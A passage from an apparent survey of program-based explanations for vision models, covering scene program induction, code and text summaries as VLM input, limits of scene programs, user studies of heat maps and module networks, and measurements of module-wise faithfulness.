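In the first stage, a neural network takes as input the drawing and a rendering of its commands so far, and proposes the next command. It can draw a circle, a rectangle or a line, with or without an arrowhead or dashes, or stop. All coordinates lie on a 16-by-16 grid. The network learned this from 100,000 randomly generated diagrams.

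The network can't undo a wrong command, so the system keeps many partial drawings at once. It renders each one, drops those that look least like the target, and continues from the rest. This search technique is called sequential Monte Carlo. After training on diagrams with at most twelve objects, the network combined with the search came close to the best possible score on diagrams with twice as many, though neither did well alone.

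Hand drawings make the comparison step harder because their lines never land exactly where the renderer would put them. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained another network to estimate how many drawing commands two images differ by. This probably works better than counting mismatched pixels, but the score for each redraw then comes from an opaque network. On 100 careful drawings made with graph paper, the system's top list of commands was exactly right for 63. For four drawings, none of its proposals shared any commands with the correct list.

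The second stage uses an existing program-synthesis tool, Sketch, to search for the simplest program. Sketch is guaranteed to find that program eventually, within a limit on how deeply loops may nest, but it had not finished after an hour on 27% of the drawings. Ellis and colleagues trained a small model to predict which kinds of program to try first, such as short ones or ones with loops. This cut the median search time from 274 seconds to 28 and the share of timeouts from 27% to 2%. Another network, trained to go straight from image to program, failed to find a valid program for 94% of the drawings.

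One drawing, similar to the dot grid, shows nine circles in a square with lines joining neighbors. The system turned the drawing's 21 commands into six lines of code, with two loops and an `if` that leaves out connecting lines where a circle has no neighbor. The code is compact but takes some effort to read; one line is `line(-3*j+8, -3*i+7, -3*j+9, -3*i+7)`.

**Correcting errors.** The system can also use the program to correct its reading of a drawing. Ellis and colleagues took the ten best lists of commands for each drawing, found the simplest program for each list, and ranked the lists again with a prior based on features such as program length and the number of loops. In one drawing, a reading in which no line in a pattern had an arrowhead moved up the ranking, because a single exception would have made the program longer. The share of exactly correct drawings rose from 63% to 67%. Reranking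 could not have raised it above 70%, because the correct list was not among the ten for the remaining drawings.

The gain is modest, a net improvement of four drawings, and the prior also introduced some new mistakes. But the new ranking matters for faithfulness because it lets the program affect what the system recognizes in the drawing, whereas the basic system produces loops too late to affect recognition. The program is then part of the explanation, though a regular pattern in it may come from the prior rather than from the drawing.

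Ellis and colleagues continued patterns beyond the edge of the original drawing by raising the number of times a loop runs. The published examples look right and show that the programs can support a useful kind of edit. But the examples are not scored, so they don't show how often the edit gives what a user wanted.

### Uncertainty, photographs and shared concepts

Ellis and colleagues' system outputs only one program, even if another was nearly as good. An earlier method, described by Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (2013), keeps the alternatives. To use it, a researcher writes a short program that makes random choices and draws the result. Their program for distorted text chooses up to ten characters, each with a random identity, position, size, rotation and blur.

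To interpret an image, the system works out which random choices could have produced it. It picks one variable, such as the position of one letter, draws a new value from the prior, renders the scene again, and keeps the new value with probability:

```
min(1, p(image | new scene) / p(image | old scene))
```

The system always keeps a change that improves the fit. If a change makes the image four times less likely, the system keeps it with probability 1/4. The prior doesn't appear in the formula because the new value is already drawn from it. After many steps, the scenes the system has visited are approximately a sample from the posterior, so more probable scenes appear more often.

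On more than 40 CAPTCHA images, this method detected 70.6% of the characters, compared with 37.7% for the text-recognition program Tesseract. A second program, for finding road lanes in photographs, reached 74.6% accuracy on 80 images, compared with 68.3% for an earlier hand-engineered system. Each program took fewer than 20 lines of code, and the researchers later added one line to handle rotated letters in some CAPTCHAs.

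The road program cannot describe an intersection. When Mansinghka and colleagues gave it a photograph of one, the sampled scenes spread over several quite different roads, while those for a more ordinary road were mostly alike. The spread is a useful warning in terms a person can understand, such as the width and position of the road. But this is a single illustration, and a reader can't tell from the spread what went wrong. The researcher also supplies the structure of these programs and the system only fills in the values, so it infers less of the program than Ellis and colleagues' system does.

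In a photograph taken at an angle, equally spaced objects appear closer together toward the back. In *Perspective Plane Program Induction from a Single Image*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2020) infer the camera angle together with the loop that draws the objects. The correct angle is the one that makes the spacing regular again, which allows a short loop. Their language has a command for the camera, loops for grids and circles, and a `Draw(x, y)` command.

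Their system checks a program without redrawing the photograph. It corrects the perspective, then measures how similar the image features are from each position the program's loop predicts to the next. If the program is right, every position should show another copy of the same object. On 64 photographs from the internet, the system's estimate of the camera angle was off by 4.54 degrees on average, compared with 23.75 for a neural network trained to find flat surfaces.

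The resulting program is easy to read but leaves a lot out. `Draw` specifies only a position, so the program for a photograph of strawberries made up to look like mice describes the lattice but doesn't identify the objects as strawberries or mice. When Li and colleagues use the program to fill in a missing part of a photograph, a separate neural network paints the pixels, using the loop to locate similar objects. That network failed to restore a person's head because it had learned only the textures of that one image.

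A program for one image also can't separate what is essential to a concept from what happens to be true of the example. Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie (2024), in *Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts*, infer one partial program for five images of the same concept. The partial program, or template, fixes what the images share. It leaves holes for parts that differ in structure, and leaves some numbers free. For five dot grids of different sizes, a good template would keep the two loops and the `dot` command and leave the numbers of rows and columns open. The search minimizes:

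```
λ1 * (sum of reconstruction errors)
  + λ2 * (sum over images of: length of full program - length of template)
```

The second term rewards a template that contains most of each full program. The first term limits how much the template contains, because a template that imposed too much would redraw some images badly. The weights λ1 and λ2 set the balance between the two terms.

Because all five programs share a template, they divide the images into matching parts. Jones and colleagues label the parts of one image and use the template to transfer the labels to the others. On simple colored layouts, the overlap with the correct parts averaged 82.5%, compared with 34.5% for a neural network designed for the task. On 3D shapes, the figures were 68.6% and 53.2%. These results are reasonable evidence that the templates capture real common structure. Twenty people also compared new images made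 from the templates with images from other systems, and mostly preferred those made from the templates. But they judged only the pictures, so their preferences don't show whether anyone could understand the programs.

### Code and pixels as input to a model

Recent studies test whether a VLM answers questions better when it is given code alongside, or instead of, an image. *RECODE* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) began with 200 questions about scientific charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code for each chart, and the researchers ran the code to make a new chart and corrected any answers that no longer matched it, so they had the true source code of every new chart.

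Gemini then answered 75% of the questions correctly from the image alone, 93% from the code alone, and 94% from both. The difference between the image-only and code-only results is too large to be noise.

But the code sometimes contained more information than the picture. In one question, Gemini had to identify the method whose median lay farthest from a dashed line. With only the image, it found the medians too close together to tell. With the code, it identified the random distribution the data were drawn from and calculated each theoretical median from the distribution's mean parameter. The chart doesn't show that parameter, and the median of the random sample it plots can differ from the theoretical one. So part of the 18-point gain may come from extra information rather than a better format.

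A system in ordinary use has to write the code itself. RECODE, the full system, writes five programs, runs them, and keeps the one whose rendering has the smallest average pixel error. It then looks for differences from the original and revises, for two rounds. The steps add up on the 200 questions:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 75% |
| Image and one program written in a single step | 78% |
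| Written part by part, with fixed data values and text recognition | 89% |
| Best of five programs, by pixel error | 92% |
| After one round of revision | 94% |
| After two rounds of revision | 95% |

Accuracy on the full benchmark of 1,000 chart questions rose from 58% for Gemini alone to 77%, close to the human score of 80%. The gains were smaller on ChartQA (89.4% to 93.2%) and on the geometry problems of Geometry3K (90.8% to 94.2%), where Gemini alone already did well.

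Shen and colleagues call the code a verifiable representation. It is verifiable in the sense that anyone can compare the redrawn chart with the original, but that comparison uses pixels, whether it is scored automatically or checked by eye. Gemini also sees the original image again when it answers, so its answer may not come from the code.

Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, test Perception Programs, which are structured text summaries of what a vision tool found. They aren't programs in the usual sense, because nothing runs them. For depth, a tool estimates how near each point is, and the summary lists the smallest and largest value in each cell of a grid over the image, along with relations such as one cell being in front of another.

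The researchers gave five VLMs six kinds of visual puzzle under three conditions: the images alone, the images with the tool's output as a picture, and the images with the text summary. These are the percentages of correct answers for the two largest models:

| Task | GPT-5 Mini: images | with tool picture | with text summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro: images | with tool picture | with text summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
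| Which way the camera moved | 41 | 45 | 86 | 48 | 34 | 64 |
| Which point is nearest | 52 | 65 | 81 | 58 | 62 | 78 |
| Matching points in two views | 77 | 76 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 97 |
| Jigsaw | 76 | 66 | 91 | 78 | 88 | 97 |
| Locating an object | 58 | 59 | 93 | 70 | 57 | 77 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53 | 53 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 74 |

The summaries helped both models on every task, while the tool's pictures sometimes hurt performance. But the two conditions don't always contain the same information. In the jigsaw task, the picture condition shows the puzzle completed with each candidate piece, whereas the summary gives numerical scores for how well each piece matches along its edges, so a model can pick the higher score without looking at the pieces. The summary condition also includes the coordinates of the labeled points in the image. Some of the gain therefore comes from having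 the tool do more of the task, and any mistake the tool makes ends up in the summary.

In a further experiment that better isolates the effect of the format, Janjua and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini to write the depth summary itself from the depth picture. It put the cells in roughly the right order on a 3-by-3 grid, but on finer grids its order was almost unrelated to the true one. When it answered questions from its own summaries, its accuracy stayed around 50% as the grid became finer, whereas with correct summaries it rose. The model evidently can't read a depth picture well.

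Most people would see at a glance which of two chairs is closer on a depth picture that shows near things as bright and far things as dark. Few would want to compare the chairs using a 16-by-16 summary, which has 256 cells, each with a location and two depth values. The summary helped the model most, but it is probably among the hardest formats for a person to use.

A gain in machine accuracy isn't evidence of human understanding, mainly because VLMs have a weakness with images that people don't share. A person who can solve a typed equation can also solve it in a photograph of the page. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) finds that models often do worse with a picture of a text than with the text itself, mainly because they reason less before answering rather than because they misread it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) finds the same gap for every model it tests on a set of mathematics problems,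 and *SEAM* (2025) finds that models also agree with each other less when equivalent content comes as an image.

Code probably helps people sometimes, because a short loop is easy to read, but someone who wanted to know which bar is tallest would usually prefer the chart. RECODE's 93% measures what Gemini can do with plotting code, so finding out when code helps people would take experiments with people.

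### Where scene programs break

Texture and irregular outlines are hard to describe in any language of simple shapes. In *VCode*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to redraw images, many of them photographs, as SVG, a text format that describes shapes by their coordinates. A separate model then answered questions about each original image from the redrawn version alone. It got 46.8% right with redraws from GPT-5, the best of the VLMs working without added tools, compared with 61.7% when it saw the originals. Adding object detectors and rounds of revision to another VLM raised the score on its redraws from 41.7% to 54.0%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less of the image.

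People's scores also fell, from 50.4% on the originals to 40.6% on the redraws, so the problem isn't just that models are bad at reading SVG images. Lin and colleagues single out irregular boundaries, such as a dog's outline, which the code has to express as a long series of exact numbers.

A longer program can redraw an image more accurately without being easier to interpret. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) notes that tracing tools can turn any image into SVG at whatever level of detail the user wants. At the finest level, the program is thousands of small colored patches. It redraws the photograph well, and a person could edit any patch. But if the photograph shows a dog, nothing in the program marks which patches make up the dog, so in practice it is about as informative as the pixels.

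Cluttered scenes break the assumptions that make short programs possible. Li and colleagues' method assumes one flat surface with one pattern, and it struggled with a photograph that contained several surfaces at different angles. Current VLMs can describe much richer scenes, but *Thinking in Blender* (2026) reports that geometric precision and spatial consistency are still major limitations in tests of 3D editing and reconstruction. The paper's system recovers different aspects of the scene in separate stages and checks each one before moving on.

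A missing operation causes subtler trouble. Suppose each row of the dot grid starts one unit farther to the right than the row above it. The natural program has `x = 3*column + row + 1`. In Ellis and colleagues' language, a coordinate can depend on only one loop variable, so this program isn't available. The search could instead return:

```
for (column < 4)
  dot(x = 3*column + 1, y = 1)
  dot(x = 3*column + 2, y = 4)
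  dot(x = 3*column + 3, y = 7)
```

This program is short and draws exactly the right picture. But it records the slant only as three separate numbers, so changing one of them can't add a row. Li and colleagues' language does allow both loop variables in one coordinate, so it could state the rule for the slant directly. A reader who sees only this program can't tell whether the system's interpretation lacked the slant or the slant was impossible to express.

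The slanted grid is a mild example of a program that redraws a scene well but has the wrong structure. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that errors in an executable representation are visible because a missing object or a wrong count shows up in the rendering, but this applies only to errors that change the picture. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out that code for a drawing or a mechanical part can render plausibly even after losing the hierarchy of objects, the relations between them, or the steps a designer would take to build the part. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) also lists structure among the things that measures comparing renderings miss.

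This problem is common in charts. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *What You See Is What You Get*, point out that infinitely many sets of raw data produce the same box plot or histogram, and that a pie chart looks the same if every value doubles. Yet models learn to write chart code from scripts that contain the raw data. In a sample of 200 pie charts and 200 histograms from existing training sets, 91.5% of the pie-chart scripts and 87% of the histogram scripts contained quantities that can't be determined from the image. A model trained on such scripts learns to make up plausible data. Its code may redraw the chart perfectly, and a reader could easily mistake the invented numbers for ones the model read off the chart.

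Niu and colleagues rewrote the scripts to use only what the chart shows, such as percentages for a pie chart and bar heights for a histogram. In most of their tests, models trained on the rewritten scripts recovered the visible values more accurately. On one set of pie charts, an eight-billion-parameter VLM's score rose from 53.9 to 84.5 out of 100. But on contour charts, models did better overall when trained to write a compact formula than when trained to trace the visible lines, even though the image doesn't determine the formula away from those lines.

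The rewritten programs contain fewer unsupported claims, but they also allow fewer edits. With the raw data in a script, a user can regroup a histogram by changing the number of bars. A script with only the bar heights lacks the information to do that, as does the image.

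## Studies of people

Researchers who build module networks often call them interpretable. Hu, Andreas and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this on people, so they ran two experiments, reported in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018). These still seem to be the most direct test of whether named steps help a person understand a vision model.

### Named steps against unnamed steps

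The experiments compare Stack-NMN, which Hu and colleagues built, with MAC, an existing network. Both networks answer CLEVR questions in a series of steps, and at each step they produce a heat map over the image and a set of weights over the words of the question. Only Stack-NMN's steps have names.

Stack-NMN has nine modules. For "How many objects are right of the blue object?" a suitable program is:

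```
Answer['how many'](Transform['right'](Find['blue']()))
```

As in Andreas and colleagues' network, the modules pass heat maps to each other, and `Transform` shifts the heat to whatever is to the right of the blue object. Stack-NMN keeps these maps in a memory stack. Each module takes its inputs off the top and puts its result back on top, so the network can store one heat map, compute a second, and then compare the two.

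Earlier module networks had to pick a single module for each step, and training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice in small amounts. Stack-NMN makes a soft choice instead. At every step it runs all the modules and averages the results:

```
new stack = w_Find * (stack after Find)
          + w_Transform * (stack after Transform) + ...
```

The weights `w` add up to 1, and training can shift them gradually, so Stack-NMN can learn its programs from questions and answers alone. Hu and colleagues also trained a version on annotated programs. In both versions, nearly all the weight at a step ends up on one module. Even without annotated programs, that module typically gets about 98%, so a display that names only the top module leaves out very little.

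MAC repeats one general-purpose unit twelve times. Each time, the unit reads information from the image and updates a memory. The steps have no labels to show whether a given step finds an object or compares two objects.

Hu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first experiment, workers saw the heat map and the highlighted words for each step, plus the module names for Stack-NMN. They rated how clear the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 4, for 200 examples per model. In the second experiment, which tested forward prediction, workers saw the same kind of display without the final answer and judged whether the model had answered correctly. The examples for each model included 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, so guessing would score 50%.

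| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with annotated programs | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6% to 61.4% | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8% to 69.2% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6% to 63.4% | 98.9% |

Both versions of Stack-NMN scored almost a full point higher than MAC on clarity. The module names probably account for much of the difference, although MAC's displays also had more steps.

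The prediction results are much weaker, with 109, 125 and 113 correct predictions out of 200. Only the second result, for Stack-NMN without annotated programs, is clearly better than guessing, and all three intervals overlap. If that model were six points more predictable than MAC, a study would need about 1,050 predictions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that their model is more interpretable on both measures, but their data support this for clarity and are only weak evidence of it for prediction.

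Workers were worst at predicting the version they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that training on annotated programs taught this version to produce programs that look intuitive but don't reflect how it solves the problem. The other version was trained without annotated programs, so its programs may have been closer to what it needed to reach the answer. If this is right, training on annotated programs made the model's programs more readable but less faithful.

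That explanation is plausible but untested, and the eight-point gap between the two versions could be chance. The examples also differed, because each model supplied its own failures. The version without annotated programs failed on 7% of questions, twice the rate of the other version and about six times that of MAC. Some of its extra failures may have been easy to spot, such as a heat map on the wrong object.

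The study also can't show whether a program explains more than a heat map, because workers saw heat maps for every model. It tests what names add to a series of heat maps.

*Learning to Assemble Neural Module Tree Networks for Visual Grounding* (2018) also used ratings and found that people prefer structured steps. It describes a modular network that finds the object a phrase refers to. Six people rated the clarity of 60 examples from this network and 60 from a rival that also works in steps but has no modules. They did not have to predict what either network would do. The average score out of 4 was 2.96 for the modular network and 2.28 for the rival.

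In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a study of language models without images, participants read worked reasoning for five questions. They rated the comprehensibility of reasoning generated by an algorithm at 4.56 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for the raw reasoning of the language model DeepSeek R1. They also rated "predictability", but they saw the model's answer alongside the reasoning, so these ratings don't test whether they could predict it.

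### How much heat maps help

Without help, people predict VQA models' behavior only slightly better than chance, and heat maps have mostly failed to improve their predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had 280 workers judge 100 images each, 50 for practice and 50 for the test, with the same question for every image. Without practice, workers were right 62.7% of the time about whether the model would succeed, while always predicting success would have scored 58.3%. Feedback during practice raised their accuracy by about 13 points, a smaller gain than when they guessed the model's exact answer. Neither heat maps nor a chart of the model's confidence made a significant difference, with or without feedback. The workers were spread over many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

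Workers learned about the model's habits from the feedback. It tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and it based its counts of people on the general look of the scene. An explanation of a single answer, whether a heat map or a program, is badly suited to showing a habit. For example, a trace that ended in `exists(find[rain])` and an empty mask would look the same whether the model had checked for rain or always returned an empty mask.

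The maps may still have contained useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict the VQA model's failures from the question and a heat map, and it was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a similar network given the question and the image. People evidently didn't find the information the first network used. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

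*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why people get so little from attention maps. Participants correctly predicted whether a VQA model would succeed 57.2% of the time without an explanation and 56.9% of the time with attention maps, based on at least 3,000 predictions in each condition. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image, but the maps did this about equally well whether the model was right or wrong. The maps' average correlation with maps of where people look was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones. In one example, the map correctly highlights a dump truck, but the model calls it a pickup.

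Ray and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the model's failures and used it to draw "error maps" of the regions likely to cause them. With both kinds of map, people's accuracy rose to about 60%. In one version, people recognized more of the failures (60% instead of 49%) but fewer of the successes (60% instead of 64%), so the maps worked partly by making people expect failure more often.

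A program might not have helped with the truck either. Its trace would show `find[truck]` with a box in the right place, followed by a step that names the type of truck. The mistake happens in the last step, and a forward-prediction test hides that step's output from participants. In such a test, named steps help only if they reveal the error before the answer is shown.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) reports the most favorable result for visual explanations. The study divided 90 people into six groups of 15 and collected 10,513 predictions of whether a VQA system would answer correctly. One group had no explanations. The other five each had a different type: attention maps, maps of whole objects, maps they could edit, a combination of boxes, relations between objects, and text, or everything at once.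 All five did better than the control group overall, but when the questions were split by whether the system answered correctly, the gain was significant only for those it got wrong. The statistical test seems to treat every prediction as independent, although each person made dozens, so the result is probably less certain than it appears.

The boxes, relations and text in this study came from human descriptions of the images, and the system's attention only determined which ones to show. The explanations are therefore accurate about the image but give little information about how the system interpreted it. The group given every explanation did no better than the other groups, and some participants said afterwards that they had too much to take in or that the explanations conflicted.

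Before making each prediction, participants also rated how helpful the explanation was. Those who gave higher ratings predicted better when the system was right but worse when it was wrong. Users can't tell in advance whether the system is right, so their sense of how helpful an explanation is is a poor guide to whether it helps them predict.

The editable maps are the pixel-level counterpart of an editable program. A participant drew a new attention map, and the system applied it to the image features and answered again. This group was more confident in its predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. Participants had only one attempt per question, and Alipour and colleagues suggest that several attempts might work better.

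**Heat maps as advice.** In the studies above, people had to predict a model's behavior. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) instead tested whether heat maps help people do the model's own job, guessing a person's age from a photograph. The study randomly assigned 1,058 participants to groups that received different kinds of help. Three of the groups saw the same accurate model's guesses, each with a different kind of heat map: real maps of that model, maps from a model that had learned to rely on the background, or random patches that avoided the face.

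| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and the model's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with a real heat map | 8.0 |
| The same, with a map from the background-reliant model | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |
| The model's guess, presented as coming from an AI called Pat | 8.0 |

The model's guess helped, but none of the heat maps made a significant further difference. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as explaining it. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so a large benefit from the heat maps is unlikely.

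Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, and bad maps did not significantly reduce it either. Participants rated the real maps 5.37 out of 7 for how understandable and reasonable they were, and the random maps 4.71. People rated the random maps above the middle of the scale even though those maps had nothing to do with the model's computation, so a high clarity rating for a program may not mean that the program is faithful to the model.

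These results are fairly typical, but they make heat maps look slightly worse than they are. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heat maps for image classification and related tasks. Of the 47 that compared heat maps with no explanation, 55% found at least one benefit, 70% found no effect on at least one outcome, and 30% found at least one harm. The percentages overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and they don't measure the size of any effect.

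The evidence that heat maps help people is most consistent for finding biases, such as a network that recognizes an object by its background, because that task requires knowing which parts of the image the network used. Müller discusses three experiments in which Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output. Heat maps helped when the model had a bias or when people had to learn which features it used to tell similar classes apart, but they didn't help people understand why it kept misclassifying certain images.

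In 25 of the studies, researchers compared ordinary heat maps with an extended version or another type of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in 76% of them. The alternatives included improved heat maps, and researchers often run such studies to promote a method they have just invented, so the figure shows that ordinary heat maps are easy to beat but not that programs beat them.

Müller also warns that people's opinions of an explanation often don't match how well they perform with it, and that they can perform worse with the method they rate higher. Hu and colleagues' two versions of Stack-NMN fit this pattern, but the study collected too few predictions to establish it.

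### Reading programs

A person who can't understand what a program does has little chance of using it to predict anything. In *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how much a person's understanding of a program depends on names. Their programs process lists of numbers rather than images. They come from DreamCoder, which searches for a program that fits a set of examples and builds a library of reusable functions as it goes. Scene programs from a similar search could raise the same difficulty.

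DreamCoder doesn't give its functions meaningful names. One of its programs sorts a list by repeatedly finding the next smallest number, with a function for each part of the job, but few people would guess that from the code. Nazari and colleagues first asked a language model, GPT-3.5, to name such functions, and it often named them badly. It called the sorting program `findMaxElementIndex` and gave the name `isOddIntList` to a function that checks whether a list contains a five.

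Their own system, NomNom, checks each name before anyone sees it. A language model proposes a name from examples of the function's behavior. Another language model then writes a function from only that name and the input and output types. If the new function behaves correctly on the examples, NomNom accepts the name; otherwise it tries again. NomNom called the two programs `sortList` and `hasFiveInList`.

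Eighteen students then explained four programs, two with unchecked names from GPT-3.5 and two with checked names from NomNom. They had to describe what each function did and walk through a run of the program. Their average score was 18% with the unchecked names and 76% with the checked ones. For most of the functions, nobody who saw the unchecked name gave a correct explanation. Some students noticed that the name and the code didn't match but trusted the name anyway. Others ignored the name and tried to work out the code, but usually failed.

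The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the students understood. A student can get most of the answer to "What does this function do?" from the name `sortList`, and some students did guess from the names how functions worked together. The study also had no group with neutral names such as `g1`, so it can't separate the harm of a misleading name from the benefit of a good one.

Even so, the result matters for vision programs because it shows how much a program's readability depends on its names. Nazari and colleagues could check a name because ordinary code either produces the right output or doesn't. A neural module called `find[dogs]` gets its name before training, and researchers have to check its outputs against labeled images to learn whether the name fits, as Subramanian and colleagues did. The students could read the code beneath a bad name, but a person reading a question program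 can't learn what a neural module does by reading its weights.

### Editing programs

Scene programs are supposed to be easy to edit, and *ShapeMOD* (2021) reports one of the few experiments in which people other than the builders tried editing them. ShapeMOD finds groups of commands that often occur together in a collection of programs for 3D furniture, and turns each group into a macro, a single command that stands for several. A program with macros is shorter and has fewer numbers to set.

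The researchers recruited 38 university students with some programming experience and randomly assigned them programs with or without macros. Each student had six tasks, two each for chairs, tables and storage furniture. They saw the program's text, the shape it produced and a target shape, and had up to ten minutes to make the two shapes match. They could edit the program only by clicking on a number and changing it with a slider. The interface highlighted which part of the shape belonged to which line.

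Students with macros got close to the target faster on all six editing tasks and rated most of them slightly easier. But some students found the basic commands easier to work with because the macros had no meaningful names, which made the program harder for them to read.

The experiment shows that people can edit scene programs and that the form of the program matters. But the researchers chose targets that people could reach by changing only numbers, which suits programs well. They also took the starting programs from a dataset, so participants didn't have to notice that a system had misread an image, which is the first step in correcting an error. No group edited the shape directly, by dragging its parts or painting over a picture, so the result doesn't show that a program is easier to edit than the alternatives.

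### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have explained the same vision model to some people with a program and to others with a heat map, and then measured how well each group predicts its output. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants compared only heat maps, judging which gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tests whether quality scores help people decide when to believe a VLM about an image they can't see, but the explanations are in ordinary language.

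*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) comes closer. Its system, CoExVQA, answers questions about documents and displays a heat map of the evidence relevant to the question, then the location of the answer. Participants could reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and could often recover the right answer from the explanations alone. This suggests that a short series of visual steps can be very useful. But documents are a favorable case, because the answer is usually printed at the location the system marks, and a person can read it there. Marking a dog in a photograph doesn't show whether a model will call it a husky. The study also had no group that received a program.

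Stack-NMN already produces everything needed to run the missing comparison. One group could see a single heat map for the whole answer, another the heat maps for each step, and a third the same step-by-step maps with the module names. If the third group predicted failures better than the second, the improvement would come from the names. If the second and third groups did equally well and both beat the first, the benefit would come from seeing intermediate results, and the program's readable names would have added little.

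The experiment would also need a group that saw no explanation but got feedback on practice questions, as in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, because giving feedback requires no access to the model's inner workings.

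## Checks of each step in trained module networks

In the earlier dogs example, the image shows one black dog and one that isn't black. The network correctly rejects "All the dogs are black", although `find[dogs]` misses one dog. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` has taken over work that belongs to `filter`.

A merged step like this could easily have led to a wrong answer. If `find` had passed on only the black dog and `filter` had kept it, both counts would have been one, and the network would have accepted the sentence. But the output of `filter` was wrong as well, and the errors happened to produce the right answer.

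Subramanian and colleagues directly measured whether modules do what their names describe, a property they called "module-wise faithfulness". Before that, researchers had mostly judged module outputs by looking at a few examples. Workers had rated the clarity of Stack-NMN, but their ratings didn't show whether its modules were faithful in this sense.

### How the score works

The main experiment uses NLVR2, a dataset of true-or-false sentences about pairs of photographs. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text, turns the boxes and words into lists of numbers. The modules of the ready-made program then assign each box a probability of belonging in their output.

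For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each of four modules should return. The modules were `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` (which keeps objects that have a certain relation to others) and `relocate` (which moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue).

A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box counts as correct if the area it shares with one of the experts' boxes is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size therefore have to share more than two-thirds of their area.

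Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 * precision * recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the experts mark two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selects two boxes around the black dog and one around a bush, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is about 0.57. The overall score is the average F1 across examples. It can't exceed 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box for an object.

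### Three remedies and their cost

| Network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | F1 for `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT alone, without modules | 71.7% | – | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Modules with a simple counter | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Modules with a graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Graph counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
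| Graph counter, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Highest possible score | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The network with the flexible counter is almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules rarely return what their names suggest. Its average precision and average recall are both 0.39, much higher than its F1 of 0.11. This can only happen if examples with high precision tend to have low recall, and vice versa.

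**A counter that can't see the image.** Every program in this experiment contains a counting step. Even "there is a dog" becomes a check that the number of dogs is at least one. Training has to correct `find` and `filter` through the counter, so its design affects everything before it. Two of the designs are:

```
flexible counter:  number = network(sum over boxes of p(box) * features(box))
simple counter:    number = sum over boxes of p(box)
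```

Here `p(box)` is the probability from the previous module, and `features(box)` is a list of numbers describing what is in the box. Because the flexible counter receives these features, it can learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself. In one published example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter gave the correct count, three.

The simple counter uses only the probabilities, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing them. This pushes `find` and `filter` toward their intended behavior. But the simple counter can also miscount. Twenty boxes at 5% each add up to one object, and two confident boxes around the same dog add up to two dogs. It may also encourage a module to spread its probability too thinly. Three overlapping boxes at 0.33 each give a count of about one, but the F1 score treats all three as unselected.

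The graph counter learns to discount overlapping boxes and boxes with low probability. It has fewer than 300 parameters and does not receive the image features, so it can do little of another module's work. It recovered some of the accuracy without lowering F1.

**Direct training for individual modules.** Subramanian and colleagues first trained `find` and `filter` on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs in which each question comes with a program. GQA's object annotations provided labels for many of the boxes, so this stage of training could penalize a module for choosing the wrong boxes even if the final answer was right. F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.36, with no loss of accuracy. The networks received no box labels for NLVR2.

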